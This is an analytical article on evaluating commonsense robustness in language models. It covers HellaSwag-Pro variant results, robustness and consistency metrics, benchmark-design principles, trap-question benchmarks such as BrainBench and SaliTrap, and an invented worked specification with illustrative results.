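| Llama3-8B | 66.3% | 40.2% | 26.0 | 40.1% | +0.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 72.5% | 41.3% | 31.2 | 41.2% | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.5% | 38.2% | 11.3 | 37.4% | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 43.9% | 21.7 | 40.0% | +3.9 |
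| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.0% | 47.8% | 24.3 | 41.1% | +6.7 |

The first three models have very different RLA values, but each does about as well on the variants as its original accuracy predicts. For a model on the line, RLA is $x - \beta(x) = 0.835x - 29.2$, so each additional point of original accuracy raises RLA by more than 0.8 points. Among these models, RLA mostly measures how good they are at the original questions. In the Qwen family, the 72B model has both the largest drop and the highest effective robustness, so how robust it appears depends heavily on the choice of measure.

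Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B are well matched on the originals, half a point apart, but Qwen leads by 6.5 points on the variants. Its 35-point lead on sentence ordering accounts for about five of those points, and its 10-point lead on reasons for actions accounts for most of the rest. The two models are nearly equal on the other five types. Qwen's advantage is therefore more accurately described as skill at ordering numbered sentences under log-likelihood scoring than as greater robustness. In the reasoning setup, Llama is ahead on ordering, while Qwen leads on five other types.

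Qwen's advantage might also come from Qwen-Max having written the variants, since its wording may be more predictable to other Qwen models, but the evidence for this is weak. Such an advantage should be clear on the restated questions, yet the two models are level on them. Qwen-Max came third of the four closed models on the English variants. The SAGE variants, which another Qwen model wrote, show a smaller gap in the same direction. Qwen3.5-35B scored 37.6% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 35.7%, with almost identical accuracy on the original questions.

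The slope of the line is another reason for caution, because ten more points of original accuracy correspond to less than two more points on the variants. Either the open models are equally fragile at every level of ability, or the scores on several variant types depend on the scoring method and hardly at all on commonsense knowledge. The flat results for changed scenarios and negated questions make the second explanation more likely.

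Effective robustness depends on which ordinary models are used to fit the baseline. Filtering a test against a model can also bend the baseline. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of photographs that one network had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than that network scored near chance on it, while accuracy rose steeply among stronger ones, so they needed two lines to fit the results. A sentence completion benchmark filtered against BERT could have a similar bend.

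High effective robustness isn't always useful either. On one video test, models trained to resist deliberately misleading images were on average 6.7 points above the line. But the ones based on ResNet50, a common network, were 8.5 points less accurate on the changed frames than ResNet50 without this training. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting relative robustness, the change in $\text{acc}_2$ that a technique causes.

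### How much consistency to expect

Li and colleagues' other measure, consistent robust accuracy (CRA), counts a success only when a model answers both a variant and its original correctly. They describe it as reflecting genuine understanding, but an accurate model will get many pairs right even if its answers to the two questions are unrelated.

Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, worked out how much consistency a given accuracy produces by chance. Suppose a test has $n$ pairs of questions and a model answers $a$ of the $2n$ questions correctly. If the correct answers are scattered at random, the probability that exactly $c$ pairs are completely correct is

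$$P(c \mid a) = \frac{\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{a-2c}\,2^{a-2c}}{\binom{2n}{a}}$$

The numerator counts the ways to choose the $c$ complete pairs, then the pairs with one correct answer, and then which answer in each of those is correct. With five pairs and four correct answers, 38% of arrangements have no complete pairs, 57% have one and 5% have two. A model with two complete pairs is therefore unusually consistent for its accuracy.

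Their relative consistency is the share of arrangements in which the number of complete pairs is no higher than the model's. In one of their hypothetical examples, with 100 pairs, a model with 65% accuracy and 45% consistency has a relative consistency of 93%. Another model has higher accuracy (75%) and consistency (55%), but a relative consistency of only 37%.

It makes sense to keep original and variant accuracy separate for HellaSwag-Pro because they differ so much. If success on one is unrelated to success on the other, the expected CRA is the product of the two accuracies. The lowest possible CRA is their sum minus 100%, because the share of pairs with an error can't exceed the two error rates combined. The highest possible CRA is the smaller of the two accuracies. The table gives the English results, with the lowest, expected and highest CRA calculated from the published accuracies.

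| | Original accuracy | Variant accuracy | Lowest possible CRA | Expected if unrelated | Reported CRA | Highest possible CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.63% | 70.17% | 58.80% | 62.2% | 63.06% | 70.17% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 87.75% | 60.74% | 48.49% | 53.3% | 58.27% | 60.74% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.00% | 47.75% | 19.75% | 34.4% | 35.12% | 47.75% |
| Llama3-70B | 72.50% | 41.27% | 13.77% | 29.9% | 30.63% | 41.27% |
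| People | 95.56% | 96.04% | 91.60% | 91.8% | 90.02% | 95.56% |

GPT-4o has the highest CRA of the models, but this is less than one point above the score expected if its answers to originals and variants were unrelated. Gemini-1.5-Pro has a lower CRA, but its success on originals is much more closely related to its success on variants.

In the same figures, matched pairs show that Llama3-70B answers 42% of variants correctly when it got the original right and 39% when it got the original wrong. For GPT-4o, the figures are 71% and 63%, and for Gemini 66% and 20%. If variants and originals draw on the same knowledge, a model should do much better on variants when it got the original right, as Gemini does. Llama's result on the original barely predicts its results on the variants.

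At least under log-likelihood scoring, this is evidence, though not proof, against the premise that the variants test the same knowledge. In three of the seven variant types, the original's correct ending is still listed as a wrong answer. A model that strongly prefers that ending will get the original right and these variants wrong, which could cancel out a positive link in the other types. Calculating CRA separately for each type would show whether it does.

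The two reference points for CRA are also unreliable. The paper gives 0.0015% as the score for random guessing, which is the probability of guessing correctly on all eight questions in a group (the original and its seven variants). But its formula scores one pair at a time, so guessing would get about 6%. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, has a CRA of 20.6%, which looks impressive compared with 0.0015% but is only about three times the guessing level.

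The human CRA of 90.02% is impossible given the other two human scores, which imply a minimum of 91.60%. The Chinese figures have the same problem, with a reported CRA of 92.03% and a minimum of 94.20%. The human score of 95.56% on the English originals is also odd, because three workers answering 25 questions give 75 answers, and the nearest possible scores are 94.67% and 96.00%. There may be a harmless explanation, such as missing answers or a different averaging method. People probably find the variants easy, but the published human CRA is not a sound standard for models.

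### Telling the causes apart

Several causes can contribute to the same drop, so researchers need to examine each type of variant separately. Models improve greatly on negated questions in the reasoning setup, which suggests a scoring effect, perhaps combined with unfamiliarity with the task. The changed scenarios remain difficult even in that setup, and the barbell example suggests that some of them are faulty. The table shows what to expect if a drop has only one cause.

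| Cause of the drop | People's scores on the variants | Models' scores under another scoring method | Pattern across questions and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | About the same as on the originals | Still low | A model fails variants of questions it reliably answers; models with equal original accuracy can differ |
| Greater difficulty | Lower, or equally high but with slower answers | Still low | Nearly all models lose accuracy, but stronger ones still score higher |
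| Faulty questions | Lower, with people disagreeing with the official answer or each other | Still low on the faulty questions | Losses concentrate in certain questions and disappear when those are removed; strong models often agree on the same "wrong" answer |
| Scoring effect | About the same as on the originals | Much higher | Weak and strong models get similar scores, sometimes well below guessing |

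## Designing a benchmark to measure robustness

Zellers and colleagues argued in 2019 that tests of common sense have to evolve along with the models. They proposed that once models master a sentence completion benchmark, researchers should build another in the same format, using the best available models to write and filter the wrong endings. On this view, the task itself is solved only when nobody can build a further version that models find hard.

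The method needs a generator whose mistakes are obvious to people but not to classifiers, as GPT's were in 2018. A current model asked to continue "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano" will usually write a good ending, which is useless as a distractor. Zellers and colleagues tied the future of such benchmarks to progress in text generation. Anyone repeating the method today would have to ask the generator for deliberately wrong endings, which might contain spurious cues of their own.

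Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting questions that current models get wrong is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. Removing every question that a chosen "adversary" model can answer also removes questions that test skills the task requires. This filtering favors new models that make different mistakes from the adversary, even if they make just as many. A developer could exploit this by avoiding the adversary's training data, making the two models' mistakes less likely to coincide. Bowman and Dahl would still allow occasional contests, alongside an ordinary benchmark, to compare how hard it is to write valid questions that fool each of several systems.

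They want a benchmark on which a high score requires the ability tested, the answer key is reliable, and harmful social biases bring no advantage. It also needs enough questions to detect the differences that matter. A few thousand are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but they estimate that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes a hundred times as many. The usual formula gives a smaller increase. The number of questions needed is roughly proportional to

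$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy and $\delta$ the difference to detect, so the second comparison needs about twelve times as many questions as the first. That would still mean tens of thousands of carefully checked questions.

Chizhov and colleagues start from the individual question. Their requirements for a commonsense benchmark are:

- **Grammar:** every text is correct, including the distractors. Anyone who wants to test robustness to typing errors should put them in a separate version.
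- **Sensible options:** every ending is coherent, and a wrong one is wrong only because of how it relates to the context.
- **Distinct answers:** the correct ending fits clearly better than the others. If the design allows several correct endings, they should be about equally good.
- **Length:** endings differ little in length, the correct one is the longest no more often than chance would make it, and the scoring method takes length bias into account.
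- **Content:** the questions contain nothing toxic and, at least for small models, need no specialist knowledge.

HellaSwag meets one part of the length requirement, but its endings vary far too much in length. Most of its questions also fail the second requirement, from Chizhov and colleagues, that wrong endings be good in some other context, because Zellers and colleagues looked for endings that people would find ridiculous. This requirement makes a benchmark better at measuring robustness, since a model can reject a ridiculous ending however much the context changes.

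A test could meet all five requirements without measuring robustness, since only the one on typing errors calls for a second version of a question. Bowman and Dahl's standard for validity goes further by requiring that a clear improvement on a benchmark bring a similar improvement on any other reasonable test of the same task in the same domain.

### Whether reworked tests predict more

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested the more demanding claim that commonsense scores predict how models do on other tasks that rely on common sense. They evaluated 23 open models from six families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on HellaSwag, WinoGrande, SocialIQA and PIQA. They also used a reworked version of each benchmark, two made by deleting questions and two by paraphrasing them.

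The eight other tasks covered emotions, sarcasm, false beliefs, indirect requests, two kinds of implied meaning, the timing of events in dialogue, and physical changes in short stories. Gevers and Daelemans scored everything by length-normalised log-likelihood and compared the models' rankings. The table gives the average rank correlation between each benchmark and accuracy on the eight tasks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

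| Benchmark | Original | Reworked | Reworked version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.340 | 0.335 | GoldenSwag (filtered) |
| SocialIQA | 0.279 | 0.282 | Filtered SocialIQA |
| PIQA | 0.379 | 0.373 | PIQA-RUP (paraphrased) |
| WinoGrande | 0.343 | 0.250 | WinoWhat (paraphrased) |

The first three reworked benchmarks ranked the models almost the same way as the originals did, which isn't surprising for GoldenSwag because it is a subset of HellaSwag. WinoWhat changed the ranking, but its scores were less predictive. On the false-belief task, for instance, the correlation was 0.351 for WinoWhat and 0.883 for WinoGrande.

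A model's rank on HellaSwag differed from its rank on the other tasks by 5.9 places on average, compared with about 7.7 for two random orderings of 23 models. On four of the eight other tasks, only one of the top three models was also in the top three on HellaSwag, and on the remaining four, none was. HellaSwag would therefore have been a poor guide to choosing a model for any of these tasks.

Even the correlations that exist could be due to general ability. Gevers and Daelemans adjusted for each model's size, family and scores on three tests of grammar, mathematics and science. None of the correlations was statistically significant afterward, although the one between HellaSwag and the stories about physical changes remained large. With only 23 models and so many adjustments, the analysis could easily have missed a real link.

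They also predicted each model family's scores from a formula fitted to the other five. The commonsense benchmarks helped most on two tasks. For false beliefs, predictions from model size and the three control tests alone were worse than guessing the average, but adding commonsense scores explained 48% of the variation between models. For the physical stories, the explained share rose from about 4% to 45%. The gain was smaller for presupposition (what a sentence takes for granted), and three other tasks showed a gain under only one measure of performance. Predictions for the emotion and sarcasm tasks were worse than guessing the average with or without the commonsense scores. The benchmarks also did not predict best in their own subject areas, which they should have done if SocialIQA measured a distinct social skill and PIQA a distinct physical one.

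Some of the weak correlations may be due to noise, because the other tasks were short. The emotion task had only 31 questions, so a model's score on it has a margin of error of up to 18 points either way. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

These findings are evidence against assuming that a cleaner or paraphrased test is automatically a better measure of a model's common sense. They don't show that robustness tests are useless, because none of the eight tasks measured whether a model's answers stay the same when a question is changed. A reworked test could measure that well even if it ranks models on sarcasm no better than the original does.

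### Questions with a trap

Another way to build a hard test is to write questions in which the obvious answer is wrong. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 of these, five in each of 20 categories. In one, someone has to return a rental car to an office across the street and asks whether to walk or drive. The short distance suggests walking, but returning the car requires driving it there. In another, someone whose internet connection is down must choose between searching online for a solution and calling the provider.

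In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied a similar mistake they call salience bias, in which a conspicuous detail distracts a model from a condition the task depends on. When a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, some models recommend walking. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests that combine an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, with numbers that suggest a calculation. A model passes only if it points out the problem and declines to produce a plan, so it fails if it works through the plan before noticing the problem.

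| Model | BrainBench, accuracy | BrainBench, right on every run | SaliTrap, traps avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63.0% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | – | – | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27.0% | – |

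The scores are far below what these models get on ordinary commonsense tests, but neither set measures how often the mistakes happen in everyday use, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge about SaliTrap. Experts wrote its first examples, then language models expanded them, checked the results and rewrote requests whose trap a strong model had spotted too easily. The final selection favours requests on which that model failed, so the low scores partly reflect the selection, as they do after adversarial filtering. The team also kept up to five versions of each scenario, so the 1,145 requests provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated requests would.

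BrainBench has a different weakness, its size. With 100 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the order of the best models is uncertain. Within a category, one question is worth 20 points. Tang reports that extended thinking lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on naive physics by 26.7 points, but that is only four answers out of 15. (The paper gives ten runs per question, but its totals are out of 300, which implies three.)

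Tang designed the questions to be trivial for people but acknowledges that the study has no formal human baseline. Every model always got the same three questions wrong. Tang treats these as shared blind spots, but a faulty answer key would produce the same result.

A small set can still prove that a failure exists and help to explain it. GPT-4o got no questions right in the category with the rental car. Guessing between two options would have got about half right, so something in the wording evidently led it to the wrong answer. To look for the cause, Wu and colleagues retested four models on requests that the models had complied with despite noticing the problem. When the new prompt revealed the trap, or asked about the underlying fact without the task, each model gave a sound answer in over 90% of cases.

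The paper concludes that salience bias suppresses knowledge the models already have. This is convincing for the retested requests, where the models had already shown the knowledge by noticing the problem. But Claude Opus 4.6 complied knowingly on only 13.2% of requests, and on 41.1% it carried out the task without mentioning the problem. Missing knowledge would show up in the second group, which the retest left out.

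Trap questions also need a counterpart in which the obvious answer is right. If the user wants a coffee from a café next to the car wash, walking 50 metres is sensible. A model that had learned to reject the obvious answer to every question about short distances would get the trap question right but this one wrong. Bowman and Dahl recommend expert-written sets for diagnosing particular failures but not for setting a field's priorities, because experts tend to write about problems they already know.

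### The case for plain accuracy

Accuracy on a benchmark's original questions is easy to measure and compare with past results. For example, developers can run HellaSwag's 10,042 public questions automatically and compare the result with scores going back to 2019, provided the scoring method is the same. If a benchmark changes whenever models improve, new scores can't be compared with old ones unless someone also runs the older models on each new version.

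*Adversarial NLI* (2019) also acknowledges that new adversarial questions probably cost more to collect than ordinary ones, because someone has to verify that the questions written to fool a model are correct. It adds that its writers had better incentives to do good work, which may offset part of the cost. Automated variants such as those in SAGE are cheaper to write, but people still have to check them.

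During training, developers mainly need a score that reliably tells a better recipe from a worse one. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured this with two quantities. Signal is the gap between the best and worst of a group of models, divided by their average score. Noise is how much one model's score fluctuates over its last few checkpoints (saved states from the end of training), also divided by the average:

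$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j - m_k|}{\bar m}, \qquad \text{noise} = \frac{\text{standard deviation over the last checkpoints}}{\text{their average}}$$

Suppose small models score between 40% and 44% on one test, with fluctuations of 0.2 points, and between 25% and 35% on another, with fluctuations of 1 point. The range of scores is 20 times the fluctuation on the first test and 10 times on the second. The first test is therefore more useful, even though its scores are closer together.

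Heineman and colleagues used small models trained on 25 different collections of text to predict which collections would be best for a larger model. Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise correlated at 0.79 with how often the predictions were right, while signal or noise alone had little relation to their accuracy. HellaSwag's scores were steady, but the one-billion-parameter models also scored close together, which makes it harder to choose between training collections.

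*Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), on a compact Hindi model called LilMoo, is more favourable to HellaSwag. LilMoo's developers kept the benchmark in their evaluation because its score rose steadily during training, and they dropped noisier benchmarks. The two findings are compatible, because a score can rise steadily as one model trains without distinguishing between models trained on different text.

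A measure of robustness is noisier than plain accuracy, because it compares two scores. If $b$ is the share of questions that a model gets right in the original and wrong in the variant, and $c$ is the share for which the reverse is true, the drop in accuracy over $n$ pairs is $b - c$, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose a model gets 90% of 1,000 original questions and 80% of their variants right, with 14% of pairs right only on the original ($b = 0.14$) and 4% right only on the variant ($c = 0.04$). The margin of error is 1.9 points either way for its original accuracy and 2.6 points for the ten-point drop. If a second model has a similar drop, the difference between the two drops has a margin of about 3.6 points. Small differences in robustness between training recipes will therefore be hard to detect, which gives developers comparing recipes good reason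 to prefer plain accuracy. However, plain accuracy can't show whether a model's answers stay correct when the question changes.

### A worked specification

The following invented family of questions combines several of these proposals. The four endings are the same in every version:

1. opens the lock and walks in
2. calls a locksmith for help
3. paints the frame dark green
4. measures the step for a mat

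All four are grammatical, fit some ordinary situation and are 26 or 27 characters long.

| Version | Context | Correct ending |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nina lives alone. She comes home from work and has her house key with her. At the locked front door, she | 1 |
| Restatement | Nina, who lives by herself, gets back from work with her house key in her bag. Her front door is locked, so she | 1 |
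| Negation | Nina lives alone. She comes home from work and does not have her house key with her. At the locked front door, she | 2 |
| Context-free control | She | none |

The negation changes a fact in the context, so the model still has to choose the most plausible ending. This avoids the problem with HellaSwag-Pro's negated questions, in which the correct option was the least plausible one. A model that reads only the endings has to give the same answer to the original and the negation, so it can't get both right. The control shows which ending the model prefers without any information about Nina.

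Five people answer each of the first three versions, and nobody sees more than one version from the same family. A family stays in the test only if at least four of the five choose the official ending for each of these versions. A different group then answers a sample of the remaining questions to provide the human score, since the first group's answers were used to select those questions. No model's answers are used in the selection, so questions aren't chosen for being hard for a particular model.

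Bowman and Dahl put the minimum time for a simple labelling task at 45 seconds. At that speed and $15 an hour, the first check would cost about $2,800 for 1,000 families. Writing the questions and replacing the rejected ones would cost extra.

The model sees all four endings and writes the number of its choice. The evaluator runs each version four times, rotating the endings so that each one appears once in every position, and averages the scores. Unreadable answers are counted separately from wrong ones. A second, identical set of runs on the original version shows how often the model changes its answer when the input is the same. Small models that can't follow the instructions get byte-normalised log-likelihood scoring on every version, and their results go in a separate table.

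**The comparison to report.** The main result is each model's accuracy on the three versions beside the human scores, together with the share of families in which it gets both the original and the negation right. These invented results are for 1,000 families:

| | Original | Restatement | Negation | Original and negation both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 97% | 96% | 94% |
| Model A | 90% | 89% | 60% | 52% |
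| Model B | 80% | 79% | 77% | 68% |
| A rule that ignores the context | 60% | 60% | 20% | 0% |

Model A has higher plain accuracy than Model B, but it loses 30 points on the negations, while Model B loses three and people lose one. Neither model loses much accuracy on the restatement. If A's wrong answers to the negations are mostly the endings it chose in the control, it is probably relying on what usually happens at front doors and ignoring the missing key. With more models, the evaluator could also calculate effective robustness by comparing A with other models that score about 90% on the originals.

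The remaining alternative explanation is that A lacks knowledge of what locksmiths do. The evaluator can check this by asking A whom people call when they are locked out. If A answers correctly but still completes the passage with Nina opening the door without her key, it has the knowledge but fails to apply it.
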